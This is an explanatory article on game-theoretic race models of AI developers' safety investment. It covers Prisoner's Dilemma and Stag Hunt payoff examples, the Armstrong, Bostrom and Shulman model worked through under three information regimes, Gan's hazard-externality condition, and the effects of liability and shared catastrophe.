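# Race models of how much competing AI developers invest in safety

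## What a race model is

A race model is a formal model in which rivals gain by finishing first and can finish sooner by putting less into safety. The rivals here are AI developers, usually companies and sometimes countries, racing to build an AI system powerful enough to put its owner well ahead of everyone else. The danger is a catastrophe, which most authors take to mean that people lose control of such a system. A developer has limited money, computing power and skilled staff, so whatever it uses to lower the chance of catastrophe (its safety effort) it cannot use to go faster. Economists and AI researchers build race models to work out how much safety effort a developer will make when a rival may finish first.

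*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with the call that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made in September 2026 to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. The obstacle they see is that a firm may expect its own restraint to do nothing but hand the lead to a competitor that keeps going. This argument needs no mathematics, but it leaves open how much safety developers give up, whether a third or a tenth rival makes things worse, and whether the danger could become so large that developers slow down voluntarily. To build a model, an author has to specify who gains what and when. The answers then follow from those assumptions, which may be wrong.

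### Games and equilibrium

Race models use game theory. *Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2002) defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the combinations of actions that all of them might choose. Preferences over combinations make it a game, because how well one player does depends on what the others do. Economists usually express these preferences as payoffs, numbers that are higher for outcomes the player likes better. When luck plays a role, as it does in any race, the payoff is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

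A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is choosing a best response, so no player gains by changing its own action alone. An equilibrium may still be bad for every player.

Osborne splits the idea of equilibrium into two assumptions: each player chooses the best action given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. He justifies the second by experience, since people who have played a game many times know how their opponents tend to act. Developers may run a race only once, however, so they may lack that experience. Most race models use equilibrium anyway, assuming that a developer can work out a rival's incentives without having watched it race before.

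### Two developers, each careful or fast

In a simple example, two developers, A and B, each choose once between being careful and being fast. If the race ends safely, the winner gets a prize worth 100 and the loser gets 0. If it ends in catastrophe, each loses 50, whoever caused it. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one has a 90 percent chance of winning. A careful winner never causes a catastrophe, while a fast winner has a 20 percent chance of causing one. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

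If both developers are careful, each has a 50 percent chance of winning 100 and there is no risk of catastrophe, so each expects 50. If both are fast, there is an 80 percent chance that the race ends safely, in which case each expects 50, and a 20 percent chance that each loses 50. Each therefore expects 40 − 10 = 30.

In the mixed case, suppose A is fast and B is careful. A wins with probability 0.9, and a win is now worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70 on average, so A's expected payoff is 0.9 × 70 = 63. B has a 10 percent chance at the full prize, which is worth 10 on average. But B also suffers the catastrophe if A wins and things go wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and lowers B's expected payoff by 9, to 1.

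| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 1, B gets 63 |
| A is fast | A gets 63, B gets 1 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

A does better by being fast whether B is careful (63 against 50) or fast (30 against 1). The same is true for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to be fast. Each then expects 30, with a one in five chance of catastrophe, although both would prefer the outcome in which both are careful, where each expects 50 and there is no chance of catastrophe. Game theorists call this structure the Prisoner's Dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each inform on the other and both serve longer sentences than if they had kept quiet.

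A has two separate incentives to choose speed here, and much of the literature is about distinguishing them. One is the contest, a competition for a prize in which each player's effort raises its own chance of winning and lowers everyone else's. If B is careful, switching from careful to fast raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent. If speed were harmless, this would transfer 40 in expected value from B to A without increasing the total.

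The other force is an externality, a cost or benefit that one party's choice imposes on others and that the party therefore leaves out of its decision. A's switch creates a risk that costs the two developers 36 in total. A takes into account the 27 it bears, so its net gain is 13 rather than 40, but it ignores the 9 that fall on B. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this kind of neglected risk the hazard externality, where hazard is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet.

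In the example, the contest matters more than A's disregard for B's losses. If A cared about B's loss of 9 as much as its own losses, it would still gain 4 by being fast. Without the contest, each developer would win half the time whatever its speed, and being careful would be its best response to either choice by the other. Gan also finds that the contest supplies most of the pressure to race in a baseline scenario with three developers, though its share depends on the assumed danger and on the order in which one removes the two forces.

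Suppose each developer in the example rates a catastrophe at −1,000, ten times as bad as the prize is good. Being careful is now the best response to a careful rival, but being fast is still the best response to a fast one, so both being careful and both being fast are equilibria. Against a fast rival, being fast has an expected payoff of −160, compared with −170 for being careful, because switching to careful lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 20 to 18 percent and gives up most of the developer's chance at the prize.

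Raising the probability of catastrophe has a similar effect. With the loss back at 50, both developers being fast is the only equilibrium when the risk from a fast winner is below about 30 percent. Between about 30 and 73 percent, both being fast and both being careful are equilibria, and above that, both being careful is the only equilibrium. The middle range resembles the Stag Hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does and to look after itself if the other does not. Osborne notes that arms races have been modeled both as a Prisoner's Dilemma and as a version of the Stag Hunt, and that the choice between them depends on whether a country would rather be the only one armed or have no country armed.

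Other models have the same three ranges. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a game with different payoffs, in which two safe developers earn 59 each and a safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 5.4. If each developer stays safe or unsafe throughout, the only equilibrium below a risk of about 51.5 percent is for both to be unsafe. From there up to about 92.1 percent, both being safe is also an equilibrium, and above that it is the only one. Fudenberg and Koh get the same pattern from a much richer model, in which two firms adjust their speed continuously. The firms race at low risk and may either race or hold back at intermediate risk. At high risk, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing no longer is. So the claim that competition "must" lead to a race to the bottom assumes something about how large the danger is and how well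 it is understood.

### From patent races to AI races

Economists modelled races long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In the late 1970s and the 1980s they studied the patent race, in which several firms try to make the same invention and only the first gets the patent. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, developed the basic model. Vickers (1985) sets it out in a common notation in *Patent Races and Market Structure*.

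Each firm chooses its research effort x once, at the start, and pays a cost c(x). More effort makes it more likely to succeed at any moment. Let X be the total effort of all firms, V the value of the prize, and r the rate at which firms discount the future. A firm's chance of being first is its share of the total effort, x/X, so a firm making three quarters of the effort wins three times in four. The average wait until a firm succeeds is 1/X. Combining these gives an expected payoff of xV/(r + X) − c(x).

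A bigger prize makes every firm work harder. Adding firms makes each of them work less, since each is less likely to win, but total effort still goes up and the invention arrives sooner. However, when Lee and Wilde (1980) had firms pay for research as they went along instead of in one sum at the start, each firm's rate of effort rose with the number of rivals. Vickers points out that the two results do not really contradict each other, because one concerns a total outlay and the other a rate of spending. Still, the difference is a reason to doubt that rivalry has a single effect on effort.

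Later models let firms react to each other during the race. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), two players advance towards a finishing line for a prize they cannot share, and the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When progress is uncertain, the players' efforts depend on their relative positions. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap between them narrows.

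These models included speed and a prize, and could already show firms moving too fast. Dasgupta and Stiglitz concluded that competition may push research beyond the socially best level. But in these models racing wasted only effort and money. The invention hurt nobody, and a firm that lost the race lost only its research costs. Dasgupta and Stiglitz even worried that firms in a market might take too few risks in their research.

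AI race models add a catastrophe that the loser suffers along with the winner, and they let a developer gain speed by cutting safety as well as by spending money. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman introduced both features in a 2013 model in which, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, firms cut safety to improve their chance of winning, which encourages their competitors to do the same. In some later models, developers don't choose their safety effort directly. In Fudenberg and Koh's, safety advances at a fixed pace and firms decide how far ahead of it to go. In Gan's, safety effort is fixed and each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Holding back is still the careful choice in both, since it gives safety work time to catch up.

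The question of how much to invest in safety now extends to AI systems that do research. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that progress could accelerate dramatically if such systems begin to speed up AI research. A developer that owns them must decide how much of their labour to devote to making AI more capable and how much to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

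### Where the models differ

Most of what later authors disagree about corresponds to something in the example of A and B that one could set differently.

- Whom a catastrophe harms. A and B both lose 50. In the game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, the risk falls only on the developer who was unsafe, and a careful rival's payoff does not depend on it. Neither game counts the public's losses.
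- How many rivals there are. As with patents, the effort of each developer and the total risk can move in opposite directions when another one joins.
- How far apart the developers are, and how hostile. A and B start level, and neither minds the other's success except for the lost prize. It also matters how much speed is worth: if a fast developer beat a careful one only 60 percent of the time, being careful would be the best response to either choice.
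- What developers know. A and B know all the odds. Real developers have to guess how far along their rivals are, and how dangerous the technology is.
- Whether they can commit. If A could bind itself to be careful provided that B is, and B could do the same and check, they would be choosing between 50 and 30. In the example neither can.
- Whether safety work also sells. If being careful brought in extra revenue worth 30, whatever happened in the race, both developers would choose it without any agreement.
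- What shape the prize has. If coming second in a race that ends safely were worth 40 instead of nothing, a careful A facing a careful B would expect 70 and could get only 67 by speeding up. Both being careful would then be an equilibrium, although both being fast would remain one too.

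## The first formal model of an AI race, step by step

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, replaced the choice between careful and fast with a sliding scale and allowed any number of rivals. They wrote it as a short technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and the journal *AI and Society* published a version under the same title in 2016. The model is appealing partly because it has only four ingredients, so a reader can check every result by hand.

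### The set-up

In the model, n developers, which Armstrong and colleagues call teams, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. The other teams never switch their systems on, so their precautions don't affect the risk.

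A team gets 1 if it wins the race safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a catastrophe. Here e is the team's enmity towards its rivals, which is the same for every pair of teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a catastrophe. At an enmity of 0.4, the example in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a rival's success is 40 percent as bad as a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a catastrophe to a rival's success.

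Going from complete safety to none always adds 1 to a team's score, so µ measures how much capability can vary compared with what a team gains by skipping safety. If µ is 10, the most capable team will usually win whatever precautions anyone takes. The winner depends almost entirely on how much safety each team gives up if µ is 0.1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. If both choose complete safety, their scores are 0.2 and −0.1, so the more capable team wins and nothing goes wrong. But the weaker team could win by cutting its safety to 0.65, which raises its score to 0.25. Its expected payoff would then be 0.65, compared with 1 − e if it stayed behind, so it gains by cutting safety whenever its enmity, e, is above 0.35.

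Safety precautions slow a team down, but a team still wants some. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that the winner has to live with the AI it builds. If precautions only slowed teams down, no team would take any, even without a rival. In the model, a team that wins with no safety (s = 0) gains nothing.

To find the equilibrium, suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This slightly raises its chance of winning. A rival that the team only just overtakes has about the same safety level, s, so winning in its place is worth s − (1 − e)s, or se. But the cut also makes the team's AI less safe by ε in all the cases in which it would have won anyway. In equilibrium, the expected gain and loss are equal. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach this point by repeatedly reducing their precautions a little in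 response to one another.

How large the benefit and the cost are depends on what the teams know, and the report works through three cases.

### No information

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote. Organisations knew how much money and staff they had, but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

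All teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. The cost of the cut is ε/n. The cut changes the outcome only if the team would otherwise have finished less than ε behind the leader, and the chance of that is ε/µ. It doesn't depend on the number of teams: with more rivals there are more that could be just ahead, but it is less likely that the team is near the front at all, and the two effects cancel. The benefit is therefore εse/µ. Setting it equal to ε/n gives

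s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 if µ/(en) is more than 1. Two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1.5 would each choose a safety level of 0.75.

### Private information

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', so it can choose its level of safety based on its capability. More capable teams still finish ahead of less capable ones, since otherwise a capable team would do better by discarding some of its capability. A team with capability c therefore wins if all n − 1 others are less capable, which has probability (c/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. The loss from the cut is ε times this probability.

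The benefit takes one more step. Abler teams use part of their advantage to be safer, which pushes the scores closer together than the capabilities. If safety rises by k for each unit of capability, the score rises by only 1 − k, and a cut of ε carries a team past rivals that are up to ε/(1 − k) more capable. The chance that the best rival falls in that band is (n − 1)cⁿ⁻²/µⁿ⁻¹ times ε/(1 − k). Multiply by se, set the result equal to the cost, and most of the terms cancel, leaving se(n − 1)/(1 − k) = c. The rule s = kc solves this if k = 1/(en − e + 1), so

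s = c/(en − e + 1),

again with a cap of 1. With two teams and e = 1, each sets its safety at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.4 chooses 0.7, and a team with 0.4 chooses 0.2.

### Public information

In the third case, every team knows every other team's capability. The method of small cuts no longer works, because a team knows exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win. The important quantity is the gap Δ in capability between the most capable team and the second.

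If the leader has safety s, the second team can overtake it by going just below s − Δ. Doing so is worth s − Δ, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when es = Δ. If the leader were any safer than that, the second team would overtake it, and if it were less safe it would be taking a risk for nothing. So the leader chooses

s = Δ/e,

or 1 if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. Lower-ranked teams don't affect this, since they would have to give up even more to win.

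The teams in the earlier example have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, a gap of 0.3. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. With an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.3, and a catastrophe becomes more likely than not, even though the same team wins either way. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also gives the second team's choice, which is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is the enmity. At full enmity, the second team therefore takes no precautions. It never wins, but the leader chooses a lower safety level because the second team is willing to win recklessly.

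### The risk of catastrophe

The risk is 1 minus the winner's safety, averaged over all possible random draws of capabilities. If no winner reaches complete safety, the calculation needs only the average of the highest of n capabilities, which is nµ/(n + 1), and the average gap between the highest and the second highest, which is µ/(n + 1). Otherwise, the formulas are longer.

- No information: the risk is 1 − µ/(en), and 0 once µ reaches en.
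- Private information: the risk is 1 − (n × µ)/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) as long as µ is below en − e + 1. Above that it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ).
- Public information: the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) as long as µ is below e. Above that, one adds (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following risks.

| Range of capability (µ) | Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
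|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 8.3% | 23% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

These numbers are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure µ for real AI developers, and raising it from 1.5 to 4 cuts the risk in the first row from about a half to under a tenth when information is private. Whether the numbers rise or fall is more useful than how large they are.

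### Capability and enmity

Risk falls as µ rises in all three cases. When capability varies a lot, a small cut in safety rarely changes who wins, so teams have little reason to make one. When µ is close to 0, the teams are practically equal, any cut in safety wins the race, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to take precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about µ, because it depends mostly on the technology. The best option they offer is to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

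Enmity raises the risk because the greater it is, the more a team gains by beating a rival that would have built a safe AI itself. With two uninformed teams and µ = 1.5, halving enmity cuts the risk from 25 percent to zero. Armstrong and colleagues think people can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

However, some risk remains even with good relations when information is private. As enmity approaches zero, the private-information formula still gives a risk of about 15 percent for two teams with µ = 1.5, while the other two formulas give none. The weakest possible team almost never wins, so it loses nothing by having no safety. A slightly more capable team would accept losing to a careful rival but not to a reckless one, so it cuts its own safety enough to stay ahead. The next team up does the same. Friendly teams can therefore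 end up in a bad equilibrium because each fears that a reckless rival will win if it slows down.

### More teams

Adding teams raises the risk in two of the three cases. With no information, the benefit of a small cut in safety doesn't depend on n, as shown above, but the expected loss from it shrinks with every new rival. A team that wins one time in five has less reason to care how safe its winning AI would be than a team that wins half the time. With public information, more teams fall within the same range of capabilities, so the top two are closer together on average and the leader has less room to invest in safety without being overtaken.

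Under private information, adding teams has two opposing effects on risk. A team of given capability still cuts its safety when rivals join, but the winner of a larger group tends to be more capable, and more capable teams are safer. The first effect is stronger at low µ, but the second can be stronger at high µ. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

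Extra teams reduce the risk only where it is already low. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two only when µ is above about 3.8, by which point the risk is down to about 5 percent. At full enmity, the crossover comes at about 7.3, with a risk of 2.5 percent. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and say that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could forget what they knew about each other. Later models vary the number of firms in other ways. In one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), which Gan summarises, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

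### What knowledge does

Armstrong and colleagues summarize the model's best-known result by writing that the more teams know about each other's capabilities, and about their own, the greater the danger. Their formulas fully support only the claim about teams' knowledge of their own capabilities.

Risk is always higher when teams know their own capability than when they know nothing. This is partly because a team that knows it is weak will probably not win anyway, so being unsafe does it little harm. Scores also crowd together, which adds to the risk. In the example with two teams and full enmity, safety takes up half of each team's capability, so scores spread over a range of only µ/2 instead of µ. A given cut in safety is then twice as likely to change the winner, and the stronger teams have to cut safety too.

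Learning about rivals as well can raise or lower the risk. At full enmity, private and public information are equally risky up to µ = 1, and beyond that public information is riskier. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams are safer with public information when µ is below about 1.7, and safer with private information above that. The difference becomes large at high µ. When information is private, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, which requires all n teams to be weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. When information is public, the winner takes risks if the second team is close behind, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ.

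Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should share more of what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and should otherwise keep it secret. They also caution that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, which teams may need to reach any agreement to slow down. Their result depends on the assumption that a small lead settles the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect the outcome, public information was safer than secrecy except in races where small leads matter a lot.

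### Assumptions that later models relax

Each team chooses its level of safety once and keeps to it until somebody wins. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the report in which Armstrong took part, one commenter objected that a lab may become much more careful if its leaders come to believe that their current work threatens everyone. If so, learning about one's own progress might lower the risk, contrary to the model. The objection is fair, because teams in the model know the danger at each level of safety from the start and can learn only how likely they are to win. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many rounds, in which unsafe teams advance faster but may suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained.

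The team with the highest score also wins for certain, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead make the chance of winning rise smoothly with the lead, at a rate they call decisiveness, so a weaker team sometimes wins. As decisiveness grows without limit, their two-team model becomes the public-information case above. Risk is usually lower when luck matters more, because giving up safety then does less to raise a team's chance of winning.

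A third assumption is that only the winner's safety counts. In real projects, a losing team's tests can also go wrong along the way, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions contribute to overall safety too. This makes teams less careful. For the uninformed pair with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, counting winner and loser equally lowers each team's safety level from 0.75 to 0.375 and raises the risk from 25 percent to 62.5 percent. This is because half of the harm from a team's carelessness now arises when its rival wins, and a team with full enmity doesn't care what happens then.

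Finally, the model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that the two trade off so simply. Customers might prefer careful companies, and AI that works closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. He thought the model was too simple to fit reality well and saw its main value in testing assumptions and prompting richer models. Many of those richer models have kept this assumption. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which studies two countries deciding whether to pause, adds uncertainty about how much capability a superintelligence requires but still assumes that more safety means less capability. Commenters on LessWrong also questioned the original model's single finish line, since a company gains from having the best AI at every stage.

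## Who bears the cost of a catastrophe

In a race model, how much developers invest in safety depends on which losses they take into account. A developer has a strong reason to be careful if it alone would bear the losses from a catastrophe it caused. That reason is weaker if a rival's catastrophe would hurt it just as much, and losses that fall on the public may not affect its choice at all.

### Private, shared and public losses

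In the example with A and B, the prize is worth 100 and a fast winner has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but the loss is now 1,000.

Suppose first that only the developer that causes the catastrophe loses the 1,000. Against a fast rival, a careful developer expects to gain 10, from its small chance of winning, while a fast one expects to lose 60. Against a careful rival, a careful developer expects to gain 50, while a fast one expects to lose 108. Both developers therefore choose to be careful, whatever they think the other will do.

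If both developers lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it, both being fast is also an equilibrium, as in the earlier version of this example. The loss is just as large, but a developer can no longer avoid most of it by being careful itself.

Now add a loss of 10,000 for everyone else. The developers' payoffs stay the same, so their choices do too.

Courts can make a developer pay for the harm it causes to the public. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and limited liability protects its shareholders from paying the rest. Suppose a catastrophe harms only the public, the law charges the full 10,000 to the developer that caused it, and that developer owns 50. Being fast is then worth more than being careful, whether the rival is careful (63 versus 50) or fast (35 versus 10). If its rival is careful, a developer prefers to be careful only when it has more than about 122 to lose.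 If its rival is fast, that threshold rises to 300. Once the harm exceeds everything the developer owns, further harm has no effect on its choice. Liability is therefore least adequate for the largest catastrophes, and it deters a small start-up less than a company with a large business to lose.

### Gan's condition for slowing down

In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any of the N developers destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. The race covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers.

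A developer's payoff is the product of three things: the chance that the industry avoids a catastrophe, a discount for the time the developer takes to finish, and the value of its business plus its expected share of the prize. A developer can therefore lose everything it has in a catastrophe but no more, like a company with limited liability.

Delay can lower the risk because safety knowledge accumulates, so developers know more when they reach each new level of capability. Delay also exposes them for longer to the dangerous systems they already have. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V, which is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard over the takeoff period. If safety research taught developers nothing, V would be negative in Gan's calibration, because delay would only prolong the danger.

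Suppose all N developers are moving at the same speed and one of them considers taking a month longer.

1. The delay removes V/N from the industry's hazard, because only one of the N developers has slowed down. All N benefit equally, so the total benefit is V, but the developer counts only its own part, V/N.
2. Finishing a month later costs the developer r, the monthly discount rate.
3. It also loses ground in the contest for the prize, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

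The developer accepts the delay if the benefit in the first step is at least as large as the two costs. Setting them equal and multiplying by N gives the point at which it stops slowing down:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A common rule slows every developer by the same amount. Nobody loses ground, and the industry counts the whole benefit, so the condition is just

V = r.

Racing developers wait another month only if doing so removes a great deal of hazard. Under the common rule that is best for them as a group, they keep waiting until the reduction in hazard from another month no longer outweighs the cost of waiting. Gan leaves the public's losses and customers' gains from AI out of both conditions.

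### What the numbers mean

Gan's example uses three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, and a prize that makes up half of the industry's value. A year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. Racing developers accept another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3 percent. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule, the threshold is 0.25 percent, about 33 times lower.

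| | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The very small research share under the common rule is workable because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do. After 69 months, 0.06 percent of a developer's computing power is more than everything it had at the start. A rule that is allowed to delay the finish by at most a year achieves much less, with a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

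The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share of this reduction that comes from removing the contest depends on the order of the changes. Removing the contest while developers still ignore the harm to their rivals lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91 percent of the total reduction. If developers first take into account all the hazard they add, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The average over the two orders is 65 percent.

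The order of removal matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard it adds acts as if every benefit of speed were three times as large, including the biggest one, better odds in the contest. Once it counts all the hazard, the contest adds 2.5 percent to the condition instead of 7.5. The split also depends on the chance of catastrophe. When Gan sets that chance to 25 percent at full speed, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap if removed first and 20 percent if removed second, an average of 44 percent.

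The table does not show that real developers are racing at this speed, because the figures in the racing row are inputs to the model. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, and assumes that racing developers use half of their computing power for capability research. Gan then sets κ so that this share is the developers' best choice. From these inputs, the model calculates the outcome under a common rule and how strong the contest would have to be to make developers race so fast despite such a large danger.

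The contest's 7.5 percent is what remains after Gan subtracts discounting and the externality from 8.3. Developers may also race fast because they believe the danger is smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent, the value of a month at the racing speed would be 0.63 percent. Discounting and the externality together come to 0.75 percent, so developers would go at least this fast without a contest. Gan finds that below a chance of about 11.8 percent, no value of κ fits the assumed speed. The claim that the contest matters most therefore depends on developers recognising a high risk and racing anyway.

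### When a shared catastrophe makes restraint worthwhile

In Gan's model, every developer eventually finishes, so only the speed can vary. If developers can also choose not to build the dangerous system, the threat of a shared catastrophe may be enough to stop them.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, models two sides, A and B, that each choose whether to build a superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. A side that builds first and keeps control of its AI gets W, and the other side loses W. The first builder loses control with probability q, in which case both sides get −D. If both build, each is equally likely to be first. A's expected payoffs are as follows.

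| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| A builds | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

When B holds back, A gains by building only if (1 − q)W is larger than qD, which means that q, the chance of catastrophe, must be below W/(W + D). This limit is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Below the limit the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and above it the game is a Stag Hunt, in which A still builds if B does.

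The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that mutual deterrence would need a chance of catastrophe well above 50 percent. That figure is right only if the harm from a catastrophe is no greater than the benefit of winning. Ash also worried about the harm from losing, but this doesn't affect the limit, because a side whose rival holds back can't lose the race.

How bad it is to lose affects how much the two sides must trust each other. With D equal to 9W and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, A needs to be about 62 percent sure. So fear of the rival's victory can still start a race in a Stag Hunt, even though both sides would hold back if each were certain the other would.

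Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same two games in a model where two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first country to succeed gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c. If only one accelerates, its chance of being first rises from one half to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting c. If this gain is larger than c, the countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is smaller, neither wants to be the only one accelerating. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.1, the gain is 32, so it is an equilibrium for both to choose normal development when c is above 32.

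Katzke and Futerman (2025) make a similar case without relying on the public's losses. They call the race a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt, and argue that the assumptions used to justify racing also make racing extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then racing risks both a war between great powers and loss of control. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also questions whether a developer benefits from going fast. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when a model of the race includes cumulative existential risks.

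It is much harder to say whether real developers are above the limit. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and concludes that the heads of AI companies should find cooperation feasible given their own beliefs. That conclusion holds only if they also think a catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good. One commenter replied that winning might be as good as a catastrophe would be bad, since the winner could shape the whole future, and that a leader might hope to escape death from ageing.

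Limited liability makes the problem worse. Suppose a company is worth 100 and would gain 300 by winning, the ratio of prize to business value in Gan's baseline. If its managers count only what the shareholders can lose, D is 100, W is 300, and the limit is 75 percent. The limit would be very different if they also counted their own lives and families. So a danger that makes a government hold back can still be acceptable to a company that considers only its balance sheet.

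### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that a catastrophe everyone suffers doesn't deter anyone, however large it is. In his model, two players can each deploy a powerful AI. The first to deploy pays a cost I, wins W if the AI is safe, and loses D if it isn't. If the chance of catastrophe is q, its expected payoff is (1 − q)W − qD − I.

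The other player gets nothing if the AI is safe but suffers the same catastrophe if it isn't, so its expected payoff is −qD. Since both players' payoffs include −qD, it cancels when they are compared, and going first is better than going second whenever W is larger than I/(1 − q), whatever the value of D.

A player comparing deployment with a world in which nobody deploys would need a much larger prize, at least (I + qD)/(1 − q). If I is 10, D is 200 and q is 20 percent, the first threshold is 12.5 and the second is 62.5. With a prize worth 50, deploying gives a player −10 on average, but letting the other go first gives it −40. Each therefore tries to deploy first, although both would be better off if nobody did. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that firms in a large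 enough market race even though reaching their goal has negative expected value.

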